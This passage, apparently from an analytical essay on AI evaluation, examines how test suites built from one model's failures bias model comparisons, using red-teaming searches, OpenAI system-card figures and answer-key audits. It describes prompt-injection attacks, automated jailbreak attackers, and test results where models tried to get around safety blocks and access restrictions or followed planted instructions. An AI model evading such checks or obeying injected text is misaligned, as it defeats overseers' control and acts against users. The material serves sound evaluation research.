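| Model | Following instructions, fixed prompts | Following instructions, search | Using tools within limits, fixed prompts | Using tools within limits, search |
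|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.41 | 2.85 | 0.31 | 1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 1.60 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.39 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

On following instructions, Claude had the second-lowest risk with fixed prompts and the second-highest with the search, while Kimi went from the third-highest risk to the lowest. The fixed prompts had already revealed Grok's weakness with tools, but not GLM's. These contrasts suggest that the models have different weaknesses, which one fixed set of prompts would miss. But Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or the number of tests for each cell, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, and a score of zero may rest on only a few tests.

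A search's failure rate also depends on how a model's failures are distributed across categories. In one run of 99 tests, CART found nothing in its first pass over 12 categories, then ran 58 of the remaining 87 tests in the two weakest. Suppose model A fails 60% of the time in one category and 1% in the other 11, while model B fails 10% of the time in all 12. With equal numbers of tests in each category, A fails about 6% of tests and B fails 10%. If a search puts two-thirds of its tests into the worst category and spreads the rest evenly, A's failure rate rises to about 40% and B's stays at 10%. The search describes A's worst weakness well, but its overall rate makes A look four times as bad as B, even though A fails less often on average. Zhang and colleagues say their rates describe what the search discovered, not how often failures occur in deployment.

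Testing models with the same budget can also favour one over another, depending on how large the budget is. A search might find one model's only serious weakness within 50 tests but need 2,000 to find several in another. Evaluators can check for this by reporting results at several budgets and from several independent runs.

### How much depends on the search tool

Using the same search tool on every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the tool may be better at finding some models' weaknesses than others'. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the tool matters by running 49 separate searches on Kimi K2.6, one for each combination of test writer and judge from the same seven models. The table gives the average failure rate for each test writer.

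| Model writing the tests | Kimi's average failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% |

The choice of writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation between searches and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairings of writer and judge and from chance, which can't be separated because each pairing was run only once. With Gemini as judge, Kimi failed 9.7% of the tests Claude wrote and 77.0% of those GPT-5.5 wrote. Zhang and colleagues compared the seven models using the pairing of Claude as writer and Gemini as judge, which had the fifth-lowest failure rate of the 49. A stronger writer might have found many more failures in every model, or mainly in some of them.

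Longer runs don't remove this dependence. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, Kimi's average failure rate hardly changed between 225 and 285 tests. The researchers take this as a sign of stability, but a running average has to settle as tests accumulate, because each new batch of 15 is only about 5% of the total. The rates also settled at very different levels depending on the judge, from 27.7% with Claude to 77.0% with Gemini.

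Brown and colleagues found a similar effect in forecasting, where they scored how far a model's predictions broke the rules of probability. GPT-4o scored 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and 0.33 when Llama 3.1 70B did. Llama itself scored 0.71 and 0.37. Both models scored nearly twice as high on R1's questions as on Llama's, so either question writer would have given the same ranking.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) looked for a more specific bias, in which questions favour models related to the one that wrote them. In this system, GPT-4 Turbo proposes topics and writes questions from sources the tested models can't access, such as Wikipedia articles. A few models answer the questions, and their scores guide the choice of further topics. For tests of knowledge and mathematics, the researchers then used the results of 17 models to choose a final topic and generated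 a larger set of questions on it.

Claude 3 Opus ranked first on the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote, followed by GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT and Claude models kept the same relative order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, so there was no sign that models did better on questions from their own family.

This is reassuring, but a ranking of a few models is a coarse test, and another bias may have hidden a small advantage. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the three models whose mistakes guided the search, which would tend to lower its score and perhaps those of related models. The final choice of topic also favoured unusual rankings. On Fordism, the history of mass production, Gemini Pro fell to 16th from an average of 6th on existing economics tests, while the small model OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. These rankings show gaps in particular models' knowledge but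 are a poor guide to which model knows more economics.

Even with a stable ranking, the scores depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. In economics, the best model got 32% of GPT-4 Turbo's questions wrong and 59% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. For harmful requests, the average attack success rate was almost the same whether GPT-4 Turbo (38.7%) or Llama 3.1 405B (38.9%) wrote them. These averages cover many models, so they could hide changes in opposite directions, and the two writers may happen to be equally good.

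Testing whether a search tool suits one target better than another requires pairing several writers with several targets in every combination, and none of these experiments fully does this. Zhang and colleagues varied the writer and the judge but kept one target. With the same number of runs, they could have fixed the judge and paired the seven writers with seven targets. If the targets ranked in the same order whichever model wrote the tests, readers could put more trust in a comparison that used only one writer. Until someone does this, an evaluator can at least run two or three different tools on every model and report each tool's results.

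### Pooling failures from several source models

An evaluator can combine failures found on several models into one suite instead of running a new search each time. This spreads the disadvantage of being a source model across those models, as the filtering experiments with several adversaries tried to do. In the earlier example, each model fails about 20% of a suite containing all of both models' failures, which correctly shows that they are equally safe.

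However, a third model that has the same population failure rate and shares half of its weak prompts with each of the other two would fail only 14% of the combined suite. It would look safer than both because nobody had searched it for failures. The gap shrinks as the number of source models grows. With ten source models, each pair sharing half of their weak prompts, a source model would fail about 15% of the suite, and a model that wasn't used to build it would still fail 14%.

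An evaluator can also score each source model only on failures found on the others, so that every attack is a transfer attack. But the models then face different items, and two models from the same developer may still be at a disadvantage if each contributed failures that the other shares. Pooling also doesn't remove the influence of the search tool. Li and colleagues suggest combining questions from several writers to avoid favouring one model family, and an evaluator would need to do this as well as pool the source models.

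Deciding how many items each model should contribute is harder. If every model contributes 100 failures, the evaluator has to search much longer for failures in a robust model than in a weak one, and may end up with stranger prompts. If every model gets the same search budget, most of the items come from the weak models, which puts them and models related to them at the greatest disadvantage. Either rule is defensible, but readers need to know which one the evaluator used and how many items came from each model.

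In summer 2026, Anthropic ran one collection of simulations on 14 models from six developers while looking for misaligned behaviour. Testing many models on the same scenarios can show whether a failure is widespread, but it is not the same as pooling. To judge whether the collection is fair to all the models, a reader would also need to know which models' answers had shaped the scenarios.

### Items on which two models disagree

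Another approach is to choose items on which two models disagree, and only then find out which of them is wrong. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* to compare how well nine language models predicted which of two sentences people would say they were more likely to come across.

With random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, the models mostly preferred the same sentence, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. They then looked for pairs in which one model gave a high probability only to the first sentence and another model only to the second. A hundred people judged the sentences, and on these pairs GPT-2 predicted their choices significantly better than every other model except RoBERTa. When the researchers changed words in the sentences to make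 the models disagree more, the differences grew, and the three weakest models fell far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers choose each pair of sentences before they know which model people will agree with, so the selection treats both models alike and doesn't depend on either one's failures. Golan and colleagues also scored each model only on pairs chosen for a disagreement that involved it, so no model had the easier task of judging pairs chosen for a disagreement between other models.

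The resulting scores are only relative. When two models disagree about which sentence is more likely, a person's choice agrees with exactly one of them, so their scores against each other add up to 100% whether both models are excellent or both are poor. A model's overall score therefore depends on its opponents. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 36 for nine models to 190 for twenty.

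This method also misses every failure that two models share, which is a more serious problem for safety testing. If both models give the same dangerous advice, they don't disagree, so the item never enters the test. Golan and colleagues needed a separate test to find such failures. They paired natural sentences with altered versions that a model rated at least as likely, and people usually preferred the natural ones. All nine models scored below chance on this test, including those that had done best in the contests.

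When models sample their answers, some disagreements between them are also due to chance. Xu and Wu's results suggest that as few as half of the disagreements seen in a single trial may reflect a reliable difference, so an evaluator should ask each model again before treating an item as evidence about either.

If the prompts are drawn at random, though, the disagreements are enough to estimate the difference between the two models' population failure rates. Suppose two models answer 10,000 random prompts, and exactly one model fails on 300 of them. If the first model fails on 180 of these and the second on 120, the first model's failure rate is higher by 60 in 10,000, or 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.17 points. Shared failures cancel out of the difference, and the effects of chance average out to zero. An evaluator who searches for disagreements can't make this estimate,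 because the 300 disagreements no longer come from a known number of random prompts.

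## Reusing old failures to measure a new version

A suite of failures found on one version of a model is an obvious test for the next version, and the next version usually does better on it. As in comparisons between different developers' models, the items were selected using only one model's answers, here the old version's. In this case, the developer has also seen the failures and may have trained the new version on them.

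### Four causes of a better score

A new version's improvement on the old failures can have four causes. One is regression to the mean, since the old version failed some items by chance. The new version may also have weaknesses of its own, which the suite misses because nobody has searched for them. The developer may have trained it on the old failures or on similar prompts, such as ones from the same template. Finally, the new version may fail less often on the input distribution, which is the improvement the developer wants to measure.

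The earlier example with 10,000 prompts can show how to tell these causes apart. The source model fails 1.98% of prompts overall, and when rerun on its 198-item suite, it fails 26% of the items. Suppose the developer trains the next version on a random half of the suite and holds out the other half. The table gives the expected failure rates for four possible new versions.

| New version | Half used in training | Half kept back | New random prompts |
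|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the old version | 26% | 26% | 1.98% |
| Has memorised the training half | 0% | 26% | 1.98% |
| Has exchanged half of its weaknesses for new ones | 14% | 14% | 1.98% |
| Has lost half of its weaknesses | 13% | 13% | 1.49% |

Against the old version's original 100%, all four new versions look much better, including the one that hasn't changed. The developer needs three further measurements:

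1. Rerun the old version on the suite, alongside the new version and with the same settings and grader. This lowers the baseline from 100% to 26%, and also removes any effect of a change in grading.
2. Compare the new version's results on the two halves of the suite. A gap between them shows how much of the improvement is confined to items used in training.
3. Search the new version afresh, with the same method and budget as before. If failures are common enough to count, test both versions on new random prompts as well.

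Without the third measurement, the developer can't tell whether a new version has exchanged old weaknesses for new ones or just lost them. A version that had exchanged half of its weaknesses would fail about 27 items across the whole suite, and one that had lost half would fail about 26. On 10,000 new prompts, they would fail about 198 and 149. The prompts have to be new because a version that had memorised all 198 old failures would fail only 1.47% of the original pool, which would look as good as losing half of the weaknesses.

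The developer can also test the old version on the failures from the fresh search. If the new version has traded old weaknesses for new ones, it fails 26% of these tests on a rerun and the old version fails 14%, so each version looks better on the other's failures. If half of the weaknesses have disappeared without being replaced, the new version fails 17% and the old version fails 18%, because the old version also has every weakness that remains in the new one.

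When a developer holds back a random half of the failures, close variants of the same prompt often end up in both halves, because a search often produces many variants of one prompt. It is safer to hold back whole families of related prompts, or everything from one search run. The halves can also be too small. With 99 items in each half, the difference between a failure rate of 26% and one of 14% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the developer could easily miss it.

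### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI has tested a succession of models on one set of difficult conversations and published the scores in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) introduced the set, called the Production Benchmarks, because recent models passed almost everything in the older standard set. ChatGPT agent did better than o3, an earlier model from the same family, in all 11 categories. Its failure rate averaged 10.0% across the categories, compared with 17.7% for o3.

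OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and later cards say that the company built the set around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". OpenAI doesn't name those models. If o3 was one of them, some of its higher failure rate in 2025 came from how OpenAI chose the cases.

The same cards warn that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment conversations in the Production Benchmarks. On a sample broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's responses would break the harassment policy, a rate more than 300 times lower.

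OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has the longest series of scores. The table converts them to percentage failure rates and adds the figures OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in April. It omits the hate category, which OpenAI merged with harassment between the two cards. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.5 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
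|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Self-harm | 7.4 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Gore | 20.0 | 12.3 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| Sexual | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
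| Average | 6.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The average failure rate on this set fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, stayed level for GPT-5.4 and then rose. Regression to the mean may have contributed to the early fall, but it can't produce a steady one, because the effect of selecting items that a model failed by chance disappears the first time any model answers them again.

The two columns for GPT-5.5 show why the old version needs a rerun. Its average failure rate rose from 6.2% to 7.8% in under three months. GPT-5.6 Sol looks worse than GPT-5.5 on the April figures, but the July figures show no difference on average. OpenAI says such changes may occur because its comparison scores come from the latest version of each older model, and because its policies, graders and datasets also change. It advises readers not to compare the scores with those in earlier cards.

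Even within the July table, some comparisons are doubtful. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match those in the April table to the third decimal place, even in the hate category, which by July also covered harassment. OpenAI probably reran only GPT-5.5. If so, GPT-5.5 is the only older model that can fairly be compared with Sol.

Some categories are also very small. The published gore scores are all consistent with a set of 65 conversations, of which GPT-5.5 failed 13 and Sol failed 19, a difference that could easily be chance. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed 26 and 27. Those larger gaps are less likely to be chance, and OpenAI names gore as the one category where the GPT-5.6 series did not perform similarly to its predecessors. The extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53, of which GPT-5.5 failed four and the three earlier models failed none.

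OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company's new flagship did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these safety tests, and it repeats the warning about average traffic. The section on challenging prompts also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (both October 2026), so a set that began with failures from 2025 or earlier has stayed in use through several generations of models. OpenAI may have replaced many of the conversations since then, but the cards don't give a history of the changes.

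### Checking a new version on ordinary traffic

Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has also estimated failure rates on conversations it did not select for difficulty. It takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, has the new model write its own version of the last response, and grades the result automatically. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reran the current model in the same way and compared the two sets of simulated results, so that errors in the method would affect both.

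On the sexual content in the Production Benchmarks, Sol's failure rate was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's (5.2% against 5.6%), but OpenAI forecast a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% on ordinary traffic. OpenAI called the rise statistically significant, though it used a lenient threshold and did not correct for testing many categories. A change of this kind is easy to miss on a set of old failures, because the set may be small or the new failures may occur on other kinds of prompt.

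OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and comparing the result with the model's real behavior. For disallowed content, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. The Production Benchmarks can't forecast real rates this way, but they show how a model handles difficult cases that a random sample would rarely contain.

OpenAI tries to correct for selection in its fairness test by dividing scores by a constant. The test uses more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, often gave biased answers. OpenAI describes the prompts as ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides every model's score by ten, and it still did so for GPT-5.4. But if ten is the right divisor for GPT-4o-mini, it is too large for a model that shares only some of its biases. Suppose both models give biased answers 1% of the time in ordinary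 use, and selection raises the rate to 10% for GPT-4o-mini. If half of that increase carries over to the newer model (a transfer of one half), the newer model scores 5.5% on the test. Dividing by ten gives 0.55%, about half of its true rate.

### Conversations that users flagged for errors

Another OpenAI test is made entirely of old failures. It uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims on this test were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. For example, a response with ten claims that are each 5% likely to be wrong has a 40% chance of containing an error, while one with 13 claims that are each 4% likely to be wrong has a 41% chance.

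Such a test may favour any newer model, since a newer model may not share the weaknesses that led to the flagged mistakes. How much this matters depends on which models the users were talking to. GPT-5.4 is at a disadvantage if it was the source model, but its comparison with GPT-5.5 is fairer if the users were talking to much older models. OpenAI says only that they were users of its "prior models".

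For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured both whether a response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the particular error that the user flagged. A model that replaced every flagged error with a different one would do perfectly on the second measure and no better on the first. OpenAI found that Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. Sol may therefore have replaced some of the flagged errors with different ones, although removing one error from a response that contains several would also improve the second measure without changing the first.

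According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. This is stronger evidence of real improvement, though still only on questions that earlier models got wrong. OpenAI could test the remaining bias by giving Sol conversations that Astra's users flagged. If Sol did better than Astra on those, the two models would have different weaknesses, and neither set of flagged conversations would allow a fair comparison.

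### Training on close relatives of the test

Prompt injection is a clear example of how training can raise a score. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. In OpenAI's test of attacks through connected services, the failure rate fell from 35.1% for GPT-5.1 to 2.9% for GPT-5.2, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.4 card that its prompt-injection tests were splits of the data it had used for training, and so don't show whether a model can resist new attacks.

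OpenAI separated training from testing more carefully when it used GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each broad area of use, along with the whole area of coding agents. *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of these held-back attacks.

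The stronger half of the attacks comes from the same attacker and the same kinds of task as the training data, so it tests whether the model has learned to resist harder attacks of a familiar sort. The held-out coding tasks test whether the training carries over to a different area. But GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both holdouts, so a good score doesn't rule out weaknesses that a different attacker would find.

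OpenAI also ran a fresh search with GPT-Red against each version from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new version and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. That rate is lower than the one for the held-back attacks, even though GPT-Red could adapt to the model, probably in part because the researchers had picked the held-back attacks for their strength. The tasks also differ, so we can't tell from the two rates whether static replay or a fresh search is the harder test.

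The researchers also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run against GPT versions that the run had not targeted, including earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. The search had not used these versions' answers, so chance successes during the original selection did not inflate their results. The difference could come from real progress, but also from training on related attacks, because OpenAI had been training its models on the output of GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. It could also depend on how closely a version resembles the models that GPT-Red did attack. Separate rates for each version would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not give them.

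### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

The tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to the full design. They include a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to draw out harmful help) that GPT-Red and other attackers wrote against earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra. OpenAI calls this "expected" because the attackers had targeted earlier models. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist the attackers it trained with, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training.

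It then ran adaptive attackers against each model over several turns of conversation. These attackers were also kept out of training and differed considerably from the ones used in training. Astra again did better than earlier models. The two tests together rule out more explanations than either alone. A model that had only traded its old weaknesses for new ones should do well on the fixed set, but an adaptive attacker could find the new weaknesses.

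An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, adds some support. Gray Swan replayed 1,810 prompt injections from public contests held in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. OpenAI released both models after the contests, so probably neither was a source model. The comparison is therefore fairer than one that replays Sol's own failures, but it doesn't show how either model would do in a new contest.

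OpenAI also built several alignment tests after it had finished training Astra. One measures whether a model tries to get around a block after a second model has stopped its action as unsafe. Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In a similar test with warnings and access restrictions, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have trained on these tests, but it may have trained on similar situations, since OpenAI penalises unauthorised actions across many training tasks.

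A test built after training can still be selected for the older model's failures. One test places instructions to misbehave on a simulated message board, where an agent may come across them. OpenAI "repeatedly revised" this test to draw out the behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra never did. The card doesn't state which model's answers guided the revisions. If Sol's did, Sol was the source model and some of the gap comes from those revisions.

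A comparison on ordinary work gave a smaller difference. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged about 53% fewer serious cases of misaligned behaviour than for Sol. The staff tasks and the message board test different behaviour, so the results need not match. The staff tasks are the better guide to the overall change between versions because OpenAI did not design them to make a model fail, but they represent work inside OpenAI, which may differ from its customers' work.

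### A failure repaired before release

Developers sometimes fix a failure within days and then repeat the test that found it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one case. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, received access to the model on 26 October. An early variant, tested with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests. SecureBio reported this on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. An updated variant refused every request in the same test.

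The repair clearly worked on that test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout. The second result is a less reliable estimate of how often the updated variant would refuse other similar requests, because OpenAI made the change after learning how the model had failed. To measure that rate, SecureBio would need to give both variants new requests that OpenAI had not seen.

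## How selection for failure concentrates wrong answer keys

When an answer key is wrong, a correct response counts as a failure. In an ordinary test, a few wrong keys lower every score slightly. A suite built from one model's failures contains a much larger share of wrong keys, because a good model fails nearly every item with a wrong key and few of the others.

### How the share grows

Suppose 3% of the keys in a 10,000-item test are wrong, and the grader marks a model wrong on 95% of those items. (On the other 5%, the model happens to give the same wrong answer as the key.) If e is the model's error rate on items with sound keys, Bayes' rule gives the share of its apparent failures that come from wrong keys:

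share = (0.03 × 0.95) / (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × e)

| Accuracy on items with sound keys | Failures from wrong keys | Real failures | Share from wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 285 | 4,850 | 6% |
| 90% | 285 | 970 | 23% |
| 99% | 285 | 97 | 75% |

As the model improves, its real failures become rarer, but the wrong answer keys remain. Wrong keys therefore make up a larger share of the questions kept by a filter that selects for a stronger model's failures.

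Two ways of making a suite more reliable also make this problem worse. One is to keep only items that the model fails twice. In the earlier example with two equally safe models, suppose 3% of the keys are wrong, spread evenly over the 10,000 prompts, and both models fail those items 95% of the time. Items with wrong keys then make up 60% of the items the source model fails on a single try, and 85% of those it fails twice.

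Selecting only items that several models fail also concentrates wrong answer keys. If two models are each 90% accurate on items with sound keys and make independent mistakes, wrong keys account for 23% of one model's failures but 74% of the failures they share. The increase is smaller for real models, which tend to make the same mistakes.

Items with wrong answer keys are easy to mistake for items that are hard for models in general, because models fail them consistently and other models fail them too. In the two-model example, wrong keys raise the source model's rerun rate from 26% to 67% and transfer from 0.49 to 0.92. A high value of either measure is weak evidence of a real weakness until someone has checked the keys.

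Phang and colleagues found signs of this effect when they filtered test sets with models of different strengths. Human annotators agreed less about the remaining items when the filtering model was stronger. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong, because some questions have no single right answer, but a model shouldn't lose marks on those questions either.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA

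Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam wrote both the questions and the answers, and a question went forward only if leading models' answers differed from the contributor's. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether a model's answer matched the contributor's, and warned reviewers that this check could reject correct answers. They didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

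If 3% of the 70,000 logged attempts had wrong keys and 95% of those passed, wrong keys would make up 15% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. This estimate is rough because contributors may have tried a question more than once and reviewers later rejected many questions.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that may be neither noble nor a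 gas. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it. FutureHouse blamed the rule that questions had to defeat leading models, because it thought the rule had encouraged trick questions.

Phan and colleagues responded with reviews of their own. Experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's. So the gap between the two audits is smaller than it appears from their headline figures. Phan and colleagues regard 18% as normal for difficult expert questions, and also introduced an updated version of the exam, HLE-Rolling.

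*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) is the most extensive repair so far. Outside experts assessed each of the 2,500 questions, several leading models answered it eight times, and internal experts weighed the results. They found that 668 questions needed no changes. For those that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, models suggested others, and internal experts chose the final version. They repaired 1,143 questions and labelled the remaining 689 as uncertain.

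Scores rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points on the full text-only set and by about 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
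| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.2's gain on the full set equals about 15% of its original failures. The revision broke one tie but otherwise left the models' order unchanged, so the flaws distorted the absolute scores much more than the ranking.

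These gains may be somewhat too large, because the models' answers helped decide which questions the experts examined. Zhai and colleagues treat failure by several strong models as a possible reason to recheck a question. They don't take agreement between models as proof that a key is right, but a wrong key that the models happen to match is still less likely to be noticed. An audit guided by model failures therefore finds more of the errors that lower scores than of those that raise them.

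OpenAI also selected SimpleQA's questions for failure, though less strictly, and estimated that about 3% of them were flawed. GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions wrong, so flawed questions can explain at most about one in twenty of its failures. For a model that answers 95% correctly, perhaps with the help of web search, flawed questions could explain more than half of the failures.

In 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a repaired set of 1,000 questions. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and improved the automatic grader's instructions. They also wanted to make the set harder. If a repair team makes a set harder by dropping questions that models get right, any questions whose wrong answer keys it missed will make up a larger share of those that remain.

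### Regrading physics questions

An apparent model failure may instead be caused by an error in the test or the grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes on six physics benchmarks. It recorded a *benchmark error* if the question or its reference answer was defective, a *grader error* if both were sound but the grader rejected a correct response, and a *model error* only if the model was wrong.

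On four of the benchmarks, physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so the reviewed questions are a failure suite with GPT-5.6 Sol as the source model. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics) and on PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and physicists reviewed the question only if every attempt failed. On the other two benchmarks, the model had one attempt.

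| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases, or 5%. One PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave neither its speed nor the distance. The model replied that nobody could work this out, and the grader marked it wrong because the key was 33 nanoseconds. On PHYBench, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

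The reviewers saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review alongside the question and the key, so their reviews were not blind. Two people reviewed 196 of the cases, and a third settled the 56 (29%) on which they disagreed. Most of these disagreements were over whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, and one of the two reviewers blamed the model in only 22. Even if all 22 were model errors, model errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 cases (14%).

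The rise in the model's score is weaker evidence than these labels. Its score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the team removed the 86 questions with benchmark errors. But all 86 came from the 98 questions the model had failed, and removing almost any 86 of those would have raised the score about as much. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different questions, but point out that the model's solution was often correct where the reference solution was wrong.

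CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, gives a fairer comparison because specialists reviewed every question, including those the model had passed. They found flaws in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The model had originally failed only 39% of the time, so it must have received credit on at least a third of its attempts at flawed questions. Many of these questions left out an assumption that the model could guess. The 95% failure rate in the Bayes example therefore fits plainly wrong keys better than unclear questions.

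The results for CritPt, a set of research-level problems, are harder to interpret. Its official answers aren't public, so the reviewers worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on the 56 problems they examined, using the original wording. Its published score on all 70 problems is 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. The reviewers could use AI tools but had to verify their results independently. If some still relied too much on a model's solution, the new answers would agree with models too often, and outsiders can't check for this without the official answers.

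### Items that every model fails

Wrong keys also leave a pattern in the scores of many models. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker models do, and a wrong key less often. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used this pattern to search for errors in seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. Most of the items involve choosing the best of two or more replies.

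They fitted a version of item response theory, the method behind AdvScore, with a floor and a ceiling:

P(match the key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same function as before. The floor c is the weakest models' chance of matching the key, and the ceiling d is the chance for an arbitrarily strong model. They fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 0, the chance of a match falls as ability rises. They flagged the item if this second curve fitted better.

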